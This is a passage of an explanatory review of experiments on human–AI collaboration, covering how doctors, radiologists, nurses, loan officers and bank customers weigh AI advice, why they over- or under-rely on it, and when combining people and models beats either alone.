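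Doctors benefited more when the task was to decide what to do for a patient. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 92 doctors five cases in a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it (interval 2.7 to 10.2). They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, the kind of drawback that Ferrario and colleagues want researchers to report.

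*From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, tested a way to improve collaboration between clinicians and AI. The clinician and a customised GPT system each assessed the case independently. The system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed, and commented on each point. The table shows average accuracy.

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clinician with conventional resources | 75% |
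| Clinician with AI, clinician's opinion first | 82% |
| Clinician with AI, AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

Both versions clearly improved on the clinicians' usual resources. Both scored below the AI alone, though not significantly, so this trial provides evidence of augmentation but not of synergy. It also suggests that the modest gain in the first GPT-4 trial was partly due to how doctors used the model. The form of the advice may matter too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment, found that neither the model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses produced a clear gain over no advice.

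Doctors can sometimes add little to a strong model's diagnoses, as a study of 40 rare bone and joint diseases shows. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, with groups of intermediate and senior doctors. A doctor group counted as right on a case if more than half of its members' diagnoses were correct. The table shows how many cases each party got right.

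| | Before seeing the model's help | After |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate doctors | 16 | 27 |
| Senior doctors | 23 | 33 |
| Model alone | 36 | 36 |

With the model's help, the doctors improved greatly but still did worse than the model alone. Without help, neither group got a case right that the model got wrong, so even a perfect choice between a group's answer and the model's would only have matched the model. With help, the senior doctors did solve one case that they and the model had each got wrong, so combining the two can sometimes produce a new answer. Individual doctors may also have been right on the other cases the model got wrong, since the study counted only majority answers.

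Pooling such trials does not yet give a precise answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies by June 2025. Two measured diagnostic accuracy in comparable ways and together suggested that doctors with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the interval of 0.08 to 32.74 is compatible with almost any effect. Two others showed a gain of about 5 points on broader scores. In studies that also tested the AI alone, the combination did not always beat it.

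Doctors and models can have complementary knowledge even when doctors make poor use of advice. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* found that combining doctors' and models' diagnoses by formula was more accurate than individual doctors, single models, groups of only doctors, or groups of only models.

### Members of the public with chatbots

An Oxford-led study found that members of the public who used chatbots identified medical conditions far less often than the same chatbots did alone. Patients lack a doctor's training, so they may leave out an important symptom and then fail to recognise the right diagnosis among several that the chatbot suggests.

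A chatbot tested alone can work from a complete written case, but a patient at home doesn't have one and may be unable to get results as good. For the patient, comparing the chatbot's help with what they would otherwise have done, such as searching the web or calling a nurse, is more useful.

The trials with doctors have a milder version of the same problem. GPT-4 scored 92% on cases where someone had already examined the patient, chosen the relevant findings and written them down. A hospital that let the model diagnose alone would still need a person, or an equally capable system, to do that work.

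### Newer studies of generative AI

The most comprehensive evidence on newer systems comes from the same team as the 2024 meta-analysis. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Hardly any of these papers were in the earlier analysis.

| Combination compared with | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
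|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Generative AI has not changed the overall pattern. The loss was larger in 2026, but the confidence intervals overlap and the figure is −0.20 without outlying experiments, so this does not show that combinations are getting worse. It still counts against the encouraging trend in the earlier data, where the average g rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023.

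Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The other 91% can show whether AI helped people, but not whether people helped the AI. Experiments that include the AI alone may also differ from the rest, for example by using tasks that AI can easily do alone.

AI agents did nearly all the work for *AutoAnalysis*, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong figures in a sample of 30. These checks are small for such a large analysis. It also excludes work that has not been peer-reviewed, so it probably under-represents the newest models.

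One large study conflicts with this average. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right and GPT-4o alone got 71%. People working with GPT-4o did better than either.

Riedl and Weidmann define synergy as the gain that comes from the joint process, and report an average "AI synergy" of 24 percentage points with GPT-4o. That figure compares people with and without the AI, so it measures augmentation. The evidence for synergy in the stricter sense is the comparison with GPT-4o alone. People also improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone, which they could not have done by copying its answers.

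Riedl and Weidmann think the conversation made the difference. They applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice and explanation but could not reply. Those people gained when the AI was right, but on every question it got wrong, they did worse than people without advice. But the two experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so something other than conversation may explain the contrast. The doctors in the first GPT-4 trial could also ask the model questions, and they barely improved.

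GPT-4o also got 29% of the questions wrong, which left people far more to correct than a stronger model would.

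## Whether people can tell good advice from bad

A person who makes the final decision can improve on a good algorithm only by rejecting its wrong recommendations more readily than its right ones. To beat the bank's model, the officer has to stick to their own judgement against it at least 2.9 times as often when they are right as when they are wrong. The average loss in the meta-analyses suggests that most people don't manage this when the algorithm performs better than they do, but it doesn't show why. They may follow advice too rarely or too often in general, or they may be unable to recognise which advice is wrong. An organisation can change how often its staff follow advice fairly easily, for example by telling them how accurate the model is, but helping them recognise its mistakes is much harder.

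### How much advice people accept, and which advice

Without advice, the officer gets 70 of the 100 applications right. Each right recommendation the officer accepts adds one correct decision, and each wrong one takes one away. An officer who cannot tell them apart at all accepts the same share s of the 23 right recommendations and the 8 wrong ones, which gives a score of:

70 + 23s − 8s = 70 + 15s

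Raising s from 0 to 1 increases the score from 70 to 85, which is the model's score alone. An officer who cannot recognise bad advice can therefore match the model by always agreeing with it, but cannot beat it.

The officer in the example accepted 52% of the right recommendations and 25% of the wrong ones, which shows some ability to tell them apart. Suppose the officer feels some doubt about each recommendation and rejects it when the doubt passes a certain limit. Wrong recommendations cause more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap. If the doubts in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the acceptance rates imply that the two averages are only 0.73 standard deviations apart. Raising the limit makes the officer accept more recommendations of both kinds without improving the officer's ability to tell them apart. The table shows the results, rounded to whole cases.

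| Officer | Right advice accepted (of 23) | Wrong advice accepted (of 8) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original officer | 12 | 2 | 80 |
| More accepting | 18 | 4 | 84 |
| More accepting still | 21 | 6 | 85 |
| Accepts everything | 23 | 8 | 85 |
| Averages twice as far apart | 21 | 4 | 87 |

Correcting the officer's general under-reliance adds about 5 correct decisions, but even the best possible limit gives an expected score of only 85.3, barely above the model's. Correcting over-reliance also gains little, because an officer who approves everything already scores 85 and a warning to be more sceptical can add at most 0.3. Larger gains require an officer who is better at telling which recommendations are wrong, as in the last row.

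Sele and Chugunova's participants showed almost no ability to tell good advice from bad, but they had no information that the algorithm lacked. A fairer test would use experts who have such information.

### Radiologists who saw an AI's assessment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists read chest X-rays of real past patients and gave the probability that each of several conditions was present. They also saw the AI's probabilities for some patients, the clinical history for others, both for others, and neither for the rest. The clinical history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray.

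Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. They measured how reliably the AI or a radiologist gave higher probabilities to patients with a condition than to patients without it. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, the AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An optimal formula for combining the AI's probability with the radiologist's scored 0.88. The radiologists therefore had information that the AI lacked. Part of it was the clinical history, which reduced their average error by 4%.

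Seeing the AI's probabilities did not reduce participants' average error, even though they moved their own probabilities 18% closer to the AI's. Participants had studied 50 example cases with the AI's output beforehand, and only 16% said afterwards that they thought it inaccurate.

Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessment did better than those who did not when the AI confidently predicted that a condition was absent, but worse when it gave an intermediate probability. The assessment also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the performance of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

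The specialists' average opinion may be wrong, and an error they shared with the radiologists would count against the AI. The results held when the researchers used other standards, including one limited to cases where the specialists were clear. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a newer model would probably be uncertain less often. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how experts use an assessment than of how much today's radiology software would help them.

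### How the radiologists misweighted the two sources

To explain these results, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines both sources correctly. They described each radiologist's final judgment in terms of odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

log(final odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(radiologist's own odds)

An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 both to their own reading and to what the AI's assessment adds to it. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the actual radiologists gave their own reading a weight of 0.88, which is close to ideal, and the AI's assessment a weight of 0.26, which is far too low.

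Underweighting alone cannot explain why some readings got worse. Someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, so the AI should have helped at least slightly. In the version of the formula that best fitted the data, the radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's assessment as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and that for one patient a radiologist estimates a 20% probability and the AI's estimate is 30%. The AI's figure seems concerning because it is above the usual 10%. A radiologist who treated it as fully independent evidence would raise the estimate from 20% to 49%. With the weights that the researchers estimated, it would rise to about 30%. But if the AI's figure reflects only a faint shadow that the radiologist had already taken into account, the right answer is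 still 20%, so giving the AI too little weight reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

The radiologists' answers show this pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates after seeing it, although an ideal reader would on average have lowered them. In cases where this account predicts that the AI will help, the average gap between a radiologist's probability and the right answer fell by 9.5 percentage points. In cases where it predicts harm, the gap rose by 4.2 points. The average gap over the whole experiment was 22 points.

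Another possible explanation is that radiologists fear being sued for missing something, so they let the AI raise their estimates but never lower them. Agarwal and colleagues reject this because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. Their own explanation fits well, but they did not preregister this part of the analysis and tested their explanation against only a few alternatives.

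People can underweight AI advice for different reasons in different jobs. In an interview with Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Moehring describes a separate experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's probability that a statement was true. They sometimes overrode the AI even when its confidence was 95%, and they did worse than the AI alone on the cases where its confidence was highest. They underweighted its predictions mainly because they overrated their own information, whereas the radiologists judged their own information about right but underrated the AI's. Telling the radiologists how accurate the AI is might help them, but the fact-checkers would also need to learn how often they are wrong themselves.

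Being good at the job does not seem to protect people from these mistakes, although Vaccaro and colleagues thought it might. The AI's help improved the performance of 48% of the radiologists, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. According to research that Agarwal and colleagues cite, the radiologists who gained most had a more realistic idea of their own accuracy.

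A coarse score might mislead people less than a precise but uncertain one. Hoong tested this in a randomised experiment with loan specialists, replacing a continuous AI risk score with a coarser signal. The specialists made better decisions with the coarse signal than with the full score or with the application alone.

### Counting the same facts twice

The radiologists' second mistake is what economists call correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest on the same facts. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, show how much independence matters with the example of a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect it in 70% of the people who have it and wrongly flag 1% of those who do not. A flag from either one means the patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the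 doctor and the AI use different evidence and both flag the patient, the chance rises to 83%.

If the AI looks at the same scan as the doctor and flags exactly the same patients, its flag adds no information, and the chance that a flagged patient is ill is still 6.5%. A doctor who believes the two flags are independent will think the patient is very likely ill and may begin treatment that the patient almost certainly does not need.

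Real cases fall between these extremes, so Amin and colleagues built a mathematical model in which the overlap can vary. The person and the AI each estimate a number using some of the clues in a shared pool. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If a loan officer has seen 6 of the 10 facts behind a credit score, the overlap is 60%. The model assumes that the person knows how reliable each source is and that their only mistake is treating the sources as independent.

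How reliable a source is can be expressed as its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everybody knows beforehand, τH that of the person's information and τA that of the AI's. The expected squared errors are then:

Person alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τH)

AI alone: 1 / (τ₀ + τA)

Person with AI: 1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA

The term 1/T is the error the person would make if the two sources were independent. The other term is the error added by overlap. Without overlap, this term is zero, and the person with the AI makes a smaller error than either alternative. The table shows which set-up has the smallest error at three levels of overlap, when the person's information is as precise as the prior knowledge. An AI strength of 1 means the AI's information is as precise as the person's.

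| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | AI strength up to 1.5 | above 1.5 |
| 67% | up to 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.1 | above 1.1 |
| 85% | up to 1.0 | never | above 1.0 |

If the person has fewer than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI improves their decisions. Above half, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, because it mostly repeats what the person knows and the person counts the same information twice. When the person has 85% of the AI's clues, the combination is never best, no matter how strong the AI is. This agrees with Hemmer and colleagues' house-price experiment, in which people gained more from the AI when they had separate information.

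Whatever the overlap, a strong enough AI does better alone. This supports letting the more accurate party decide only if people never learn to allow for overlap. In the same model, a person who combined the two sources correctly would always improve on the AI. Amin and colleagues therefore suggest training people to recognise repeated evidence, or training AI systems to predict what people miss. The work is purely theoretical, and nobody has yet measured the overlap in real jobs well enough to say which row of the table applies. The model also leaves out people's tendency to give the AI too little weight. The radiologists did this, which would have reduced both the harm from double counting and the benefit from the AI's new information.

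### Giving every recommendation the same weight

Besides neglecting correlation in the information they share with an algorithm, people misuse private information, which they have and the algorithm lacks. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), online participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They tended to settle on a point between their own prediction and the algorithm's, giving the algorithm's about the same weight each time, whether or not they had private information. The paper calls this naïve advice weighting.

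A planner might expect to sell 140 units of each of two products, while an algorithm predicts 100 for both. The planner knows that the first product is about to go on promotion, which the algorithm doesn't account for, and it sells 140. The planner has only a hunch about the second product, which sells 100. If the planner gives the algorithm a weight of 50%, the combined prediction is 120 for each product, which is 20 too low for the first and 20 too high for the second.

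Changing the weight does not reduce the planner's total error, which is 40 at any constant weight, just as changing the loan officer's general willingness to accept advice could not make the officer perform much better than the model. At 75%, for example, the planner predicts 110 for both products, which is 30 too low for the first and 10 too high for the second. To predict both correctly, the planner needs a weight of 0% for the first and 100% for the second.

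In the first experiment, naïve advice weighting, in which people always give the algorithm the same weight, increased prediction error by 20 to 61%. It also removes the main advantage of leaving the decision to a person, because people who do this act like a fixed average.

Balakrishnan and colleagues then tested two remedies. In a second experiment, participants could see which kinds of data the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced prediction error by 25%. A planner who can see that the algorithm has data on price and season but not on promotions knows when to depart from it. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged people to stop averaging and to use only their private information when deciding how far to depart from the algorithm. The planner would start from 100, add 40 for the promotion and leave the hunch out. This reduced error by 34%.

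These are large improvements for simple changes, and they suggest that people can learn to tell good advice from bad when they know what the algorithm is missing. The changes will help less when someone has no private information or can't tell a relevant fact from a hunch. Many of the hiring managers Hoffman and colleagues studied presumably believed they had good reasons for their exceptions too.

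### Seeing wrong advice before and after judging

The radiologists and planners often gave good advice too little weight. Other experiments test over-reliance directly by giving people advice the researchers know is wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to each read three criminal cases and rate the probability of the defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. The witness statements in each case pointed to either guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

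Half the participants saw the AI's assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict. The other half gave their own verdict first and then saw the AI's assessment. The first procedure resembles the one for RisCanvi, a system that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia, where officials reportedly disagree with the algorithm only 3.2% of the time.

In the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66% of those who judged before seeing its assessment gave the right verdict, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. In the two cases where the AI was right, 63% of those who saw its assessment first were right in both, compared with 35% of those who judged first. Seeing the AI's assessment raised or lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points depending on whether it was right, so participants were largely failing to distinguish right assessments from wrong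 ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether organisations should make people judge before they see the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which this improved accuracy or reduced over-reliance. In their own experiment, however, much of the advantage disappeared once the participants who had judged first saw the wrong advice and could revise their verdicts. The table shows what each group chose in the third case after seeing the AI's assessment.

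| Choice in the third case | Saw the AI first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 26 | 32 |
| Medium probability of guilt | 35 | 32 |
| The AI's wrong verdict | 15 | 10 |
| Participants | 76 | 74 |

The difference in right verdicts, 34% compared with 43%, could be due to chance. Among those who judged first, the number with the right verdict fell from 49 to 32 after they saw the wrong advice. The group was too small to rule out a modest benefit from judging first, but writing down an answer clearly did not stop wrong advice from swaying some people.

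Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong verdict, so counting just them would suggest little over-reliance. Many more ended up undecided. Some would have been undecided anyway, but the fall in correct answers from 49 to 32 shows that wrong advice can lead people away from the right answer without persuading them of the wrong one.

In a second experiment with 260 people, the statements were clearer and participants rated guilt from 0 to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who had seen the AI's suggestion first gave an average rating of 28, compared with 18 among those who had not. The wrong advice shifted their judgments but rarely reversed them, as one would expect in easy cases. Both experiments used members of the public and a fictitious AI, so neither shows how experienced officials treat a system they use every day.

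### Nurses with misleading predictions

Wrong advice had a larger effect in a hospital task. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods tested tools that help nurses recognise patients who are about to need emergency care. The participants, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses, each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with its predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant data in the patient's record, or with both the prediction and the notes.

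The researchers measured how well these ratings separated patients who had an emergency from those who did not. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they report that participants did 53 to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Suppose nurses without AI give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients 4, a gap of 3 points. A 100% loss would remove the gap, and a 120% loss would leave the nurses slightly more worried about the patients who were not in danger than about those who were.

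Synergy was possible because the algorithm struggled with cases that participants found easy on their own. But participants lost this advantage when they saw the algorithm's misleading predictions for those cases. Follow-up analyses suggested that they could not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. The researchers found no sign that participants had stopped trying or had deliberately left the decision to the AI. They think the prediction changed how participants interpreted the patient's data. If so, telling nurses to pay more attention would achieve little.

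The tool could still help on average, even though its worst losses were almost twice as large as its best gains. If every prediction either improved performance by 60% or worsened it by 108%, the tool would do more good than harm as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading. This threshold is rough because most predictions fall between those extremes. A hospital could therefore measure an average improvement while its nurses missed emergencies that they would once have caught. Nearly all of the participants were students, and experienced nurses might resist bad predictions better, though the researchers say that years of experience have not reliably predicted who recovers from an AI's mistakes.

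### Why explanations raise acceptance of right and wrong advice alike

The nursing study gives little support for the idea that people will accept good recommendations and reject bad ones if the AI gives its reasons. Adding notes to the predictions made no significant difference, so participants who could see the relevant data still followed misleading predictions. Notes without a prediction improved judgments in some cases and worsened them in others, as the predictions did, but the effect was weaker. Amin and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, likewise report that explanations do not appear to reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase it.

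A likely reason is that most explanations present only the evidence for the recommendation. Suppose the bank's model wrongly recommends refusing an applicant and cites two missed payments. The officer checks the file, finds that the payments were missed, and feels more confident in the recommendation. But the payments failed because of a fault at the applicant's previous bank. The model had no data on that fault, so the explanation could not mention it. A wrong recommendation usually has some true facts in its favour, so checking them reassures the officer much as it would if the recommendation were right.

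Explanations of this kind can still raise accuracy. Suppose they lead the officer to accept 17 of the 23 right recommendations instead of 12, and 4 of the 8 wrong ones instead of 2. The officer's score rises from 80 to 83, but only because the model is right in most disagreements. Acceptance rises by a similar amount for right advice (from 52% to 74%) and wrong advice (from 25% to 50%). If the model and the officer were right equally often when they disagreed, the same change would slightly reduce accuracy. The bank may take the higher score as evidence that explanations help staff judge the model's advice. A trial of explanations therefore needs to report acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations separately.

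Explanations are more useful when they show people something about the model's limits. The list of features in the demand experiment showed participants which facts the algorithm had left out, so they could judge when their own knowledge mattered. It worked even though it did not argue for any particular prediction and participants could not see how the algorithm reached its answers. Similarly, a loan officer who learned that the model has no data on why a payment failed would know to ask the applicant.

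Explanations can also help when they make an answer easy to check. If a model flags an applicant's income as too low and cites a line on a payslip, the loan officer can see within seconds whether it misread the figure. A list of the factors that raised an applicant's risk of default can't be checked this way, because the officer would have to predict the default independently to know whether the model weighed them correctly.

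Where neither is possible, people may still learn from results, as Berger and colleagues' tentative findings on feedback suggest. A loan officer who regularly finds out which loans defaulted can discover that the model's reasons are unreliable for some applicants, such as the self-employed. Without that information, a persuasive explanation looks the same whether the recommendation is right or wrong.

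## Whether people prefer the combination because they think it more accurate

People who prefer that a person and an algorithm decide together may believe that the two make fewer mistakes than either alone. Or they may want a person involved because dealing with a human can be comforting, a human decision can seem fairer, or somebody shares the responsibility if things go wrong. A bank customer who wants a loan officer to check the model's decision could want greater accuracy, these other benefits, or both.

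The two explanations predict different reactions to information about accuracy. Suppose the bank tells customers that its model judges 85 of 100 applications correctly, but that an officer advised by the model judges only 80 correctly. If customers want the officer because they expect fewer errors, many should change their minds. If they want comfort or fairness, the figures should matter less, and an officer could make the service more attractive without improving its accuracy.

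### High expectations and ordinary use

Participants in *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* expected combined advice from a person and an algorithm to be the most accurate, but they did not use it more than advice from either alone. Telling participants how accurate their source was increased their use of all three types of source, and they used more accurate sources more, regardless of type. Among participants with the same type of source, those who thought it more accurate also tended to use it more.

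Beliefs about accuracy therefore seem to affect how people use advice, so it is odd that people's higher expectations of combined advice did not affect how they used it. The expected advantage may have been too small. Suppose people expect a combination to be right 7 percentage points more often than an algorithm, and each extra point of expected accuracy adds half a point to the weight they give the advice. The combination would then receive only 3.5 points more weight, which an experiment could easily miss. People may also hold the expectation only weakly. They may express it when asked about advisors in general, but judge a particular recommendation mostly by comparing it with their own answer.

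The result doesn't support the comfort explanation either. If a person's involvement were reassuring in itself, participants should have given combined advice more weight than advice from an algorithm alone. But reassurance may matter less in an experiment than when people decide what to do with their own savings.

### Choosing who selects a model's inputs

In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) compared what people chose with how they then behaved. Their 216 online participants judged from 12 facts whether a patient had cardiovascular disease, and from 12 match statistics whether the home team had won a football match. They received advice from an AI system that used only 6 of the 12 facts. The researchers told participants that an algorithm, an expert or both had selected those 6 facts, but the facts and the advice were the same no matter what they were told.

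About half of the participants could choose who made the selection, once for each topic. The table shows their choices.

| Who selects the facts | Heart disease | Football | Both topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| An algorithm | 17% | 24% | 20% |
| An expert | 37% | 28% | 32% |
| An algorithm and an expert | 47% | 49% | 48% |

The combination was the most popular choice for both topics, although for heart disease its lead over the expert could be due to chance. The researchers told participants that their choice could affect the quality of the advice, and participants earned 20 pence for each correct answer. Those who chose the combination therefore probably expected it to give better advice, though the study did not ask them whether they did.

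One result suggests that people prefer the combination for comfort rather than accuracy. People who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency to worry, were more likely to choose the combination over either alternative. Neuroticism was one of a dozen characteristics that the researchers examined without a prior hypothesis, so the association may be a coincidence.

Participants then gave their own answers and saw the AI's advice only when it disagreed with them. They switched to the AI's answer in 45% of these cases. This rate did not differ significantly with who had selected the facts or whether participants had chosen the method. Participants would have done better to switch more often, since the AI was right in 62% of the disagreements and their final answers were right in only 47%.

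The study doesn't rule out an effect of the combination on behaviour. Its estimates imply that people switched about 4 percentage points more often when they thought an expert and an algorithm had selected the facts than when they thought an algorithm alone had. The plausible range is from roughly 3 points less often to 10 points more often, and an increase of 10 points would matter to most organisations.

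Kornowicz and Thommes suggest that participants paid little attention to the selection method because they could see the 6 facts and judge for themselves whether the facts made sense. The expert also helped only to choose the model's inputs and had no part in the advice. An expert in that role can hardly reassure users or share the blame for their decisions, so the experiment is only a weak test of the comfort explanation.

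However, another study also found a gap between choice and behaviour. Kornowicz and Thommes cite work by Rabinovitch and colleagues in which people said they preferred a human advisor to an algorithm but used the advice of both equally.

### Customers of a German savings bank

Yang and colleagues studied people who received advice from their own bank about real loans. The bank was considering offering a new investment in which customers would lend to individual borrowers. The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans. The network used seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate, to rate the risk of default and recommend whether to invest. It was 73% accurate on other loans.

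In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers each assessed 10 loans from a set of 24. They made a recommendation alone, saw the AI's risk rating, and then made a final recommendation. The rating influenced them, but they did not simply copy it. Their recommendations agreed with the AI's in about 58% of cases before they saw the rating and in 70% afterwards.

The bankers' final recommendations were 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.23). Yang and colleagues conclude that involving bankers did not reduce the quality of the advice. But the study included so few bankers that the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2.

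That autumn, the researchers recruited customers who were visiting two branches, 130 of whom gave usable answers. For each of 10 loans, customers had €100 that they could invest or keep. They decided once without advice and once with it, and a lottery gave some of them the actual payoff from one of their decisions. The researchers randomly assigned customers to three groups:

- 45 received the AI's advice.
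- 42 received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI.
- 43 received the same combined advice, but the description mentioned only the banker.

For the combined advice, the researchers used the recommendation that bankers had made most often for each loan. Both the AI and the combination were right about 7 of the 10 loans. The bankers had corrected one of the AI's errors and introduced one of their own.

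On four of the loans, the AI and the combination gave identical recommendations and risk ratings. Customers followed 79% of these recommendations when they came from the banker with the AI, but only 68% when they came from the AI alone. After adjustment for customers' first decisions and other characteristics, the difference was about 14 percentage points on these four loans and 16 points on all ten. Since the advice on the four loans was the same, the difference on those loans must come from how the researchers described the source of the advice.

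The effect on customers' money is less clear. Yang and colleagues estimate that payoffs were 45% higher with the combined advice than with the AI's. But they measured payoffs on a logarithmic scale, on which losing the whole €100 counts for far more than missing a profit, so customers did not have 45% more money. Across all three groups, the average payoff per loan fell from €115 for decisions made before the advice to €111 for decisions made after it.

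### What the "human" label shows

Customers in the third group, who didn't know about the AI, followed the combined advice about 5 points more than customers who did know, a difference that could be due to chance. If customers had followed the advice because they thought the banker and the AI would correct each other's mistakes, the third group should have followed it less. Customers seem to have responded to the banker's involvement rather than to the idea of a banker and an AI working together.

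This is evidence against a belief in synergy, but customers might have thought that bankers give more accurate advice than AI. The descriptions could have encouraged this, because customers in the combined group read that the banker could use their own expertise to provide a "more accurate" assessment. Customers in both groups with a banker also read that the banker's commission gave no reason to mislead them, while those who received the AI's advice alone read only about the AI and its test results. The field experiment can't separate the effect of having a banker from the effect of these assurances.

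Yang and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment in 2024 that described both advisors in similar terms. They analysed the answers of 87 German-speaking participants, who considered the same ten loans and received the same advice. About half believed that the advice came from an AI, and the others that it came from a banker who had used one. The researchers told both groups that the advice was right in about 70% of cases.

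Before learning who would advise them, participants estimated how often each possible advisor would be right. Their average estimates were 76% for a banker with an AI, 69% for an AI alone and 65% for a banker alone. They expected the combination to be the most accurate, as did participants in *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*. They also expected a banker alone to be right less often than an AI alone, so a belief that bankers give better advice probably doesn't explain the field results.

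Participants followed 71% of the recommendations when they thought a banker was involved and 65% when they did not. The adjusted difference was 7 points and statistically significant. Participants' earlier estimates of accuracy did not predict whether they followed the advice, and leaving them out of the analysis barely changed the result.

This shows that a banker's involvement can make advice more persuasive even when people have reason to think its accuracy is the same. Expected accuracy may still matter when people aren't told the real figure, since being told "70%" gave participants good reason to abandon their own estimates. The effect was about half as large as in the field experiment. Beliefs about accuracy or the assurances about commission may explain the difference, but it could also be due to chance.

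### The evidence for emotional trust

Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining effect mainly to emotional trust, which they measured by asking how comfortable and content participants felt about relying on the advisor. Participants followed about 4 percentage points more of the advice for each additional step they reported on the scale. Among people who had been unsure of their first decisions, the banker's involvement increased emotional trust, which was associated with following the advice more. The researchers found no such pattern among people who had been more confident.

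The field results fit this account, since investors are likely to want reassurance most when a loan looks risky. Customers followed the combined advice 21 points more than the AI's for riskier loans, and 9 points more for safer loans. However, the 9-point difference could be due to chance, as could the gap between 21 and 9 points.

The direct evidence that emotional trust explains the banker's advantage is modest. Taking this trust into account reduced the advantage in the online experiment from 7.1 to 5.9 points, or by about a sixth. Participants also rated their trust after making their decisions, so some may have reported feeling comfortable because they had already followed the advice.

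The experiment could also have missed an effect of perceived expertise. The three questions about expertise did not form a reliable scale, and the researchers dropped one. On average, the banker's involvement raised ratings of expertise about as much as ratings of comfort, and neither increase was statistically significant. The study found no clear effect on shared responsibility either. Only 17% of participants thought the advisor was at least partly responsible for their decision.

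The experiments therefore give good evidence that people follow advice more when a banker is involved, and fairly good evidence that this does not depend on expecting the advice to be more accurate. Comfort is a plausible reason, but most of the effect remains unexplained.

### When reassurance improves decisions

As with adjustable algorithms, a small loss of accuracy can be worthwhile if people follow the advice more often. Let p be the share of recommendations that are right and f the share that customers follow. If each decision is yes or no, and customers are equally likely to follow right and wrong recommendations, the share of decisions they get right is:

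pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)

The second term counts the wrong recommendations that customers reject. Suppose the bank in the earlier example gave its customers investment advice, with the same accuracy as its decisions on loans and the same rates of following as in the savings-bank experiment. The results would be:

Model alone: 0.85 × 0.68 + 0.15 × 0.32 = 63%

Officer with the model: 0.80 × 0.79 + 0.20 × 0.21 = 67%

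Customers would make better decisions with the less accurate advice because they would follow more of it. The officer's involvement would be worthwhile if it raised the share of advice that customers follow from 68% to more than 71%.

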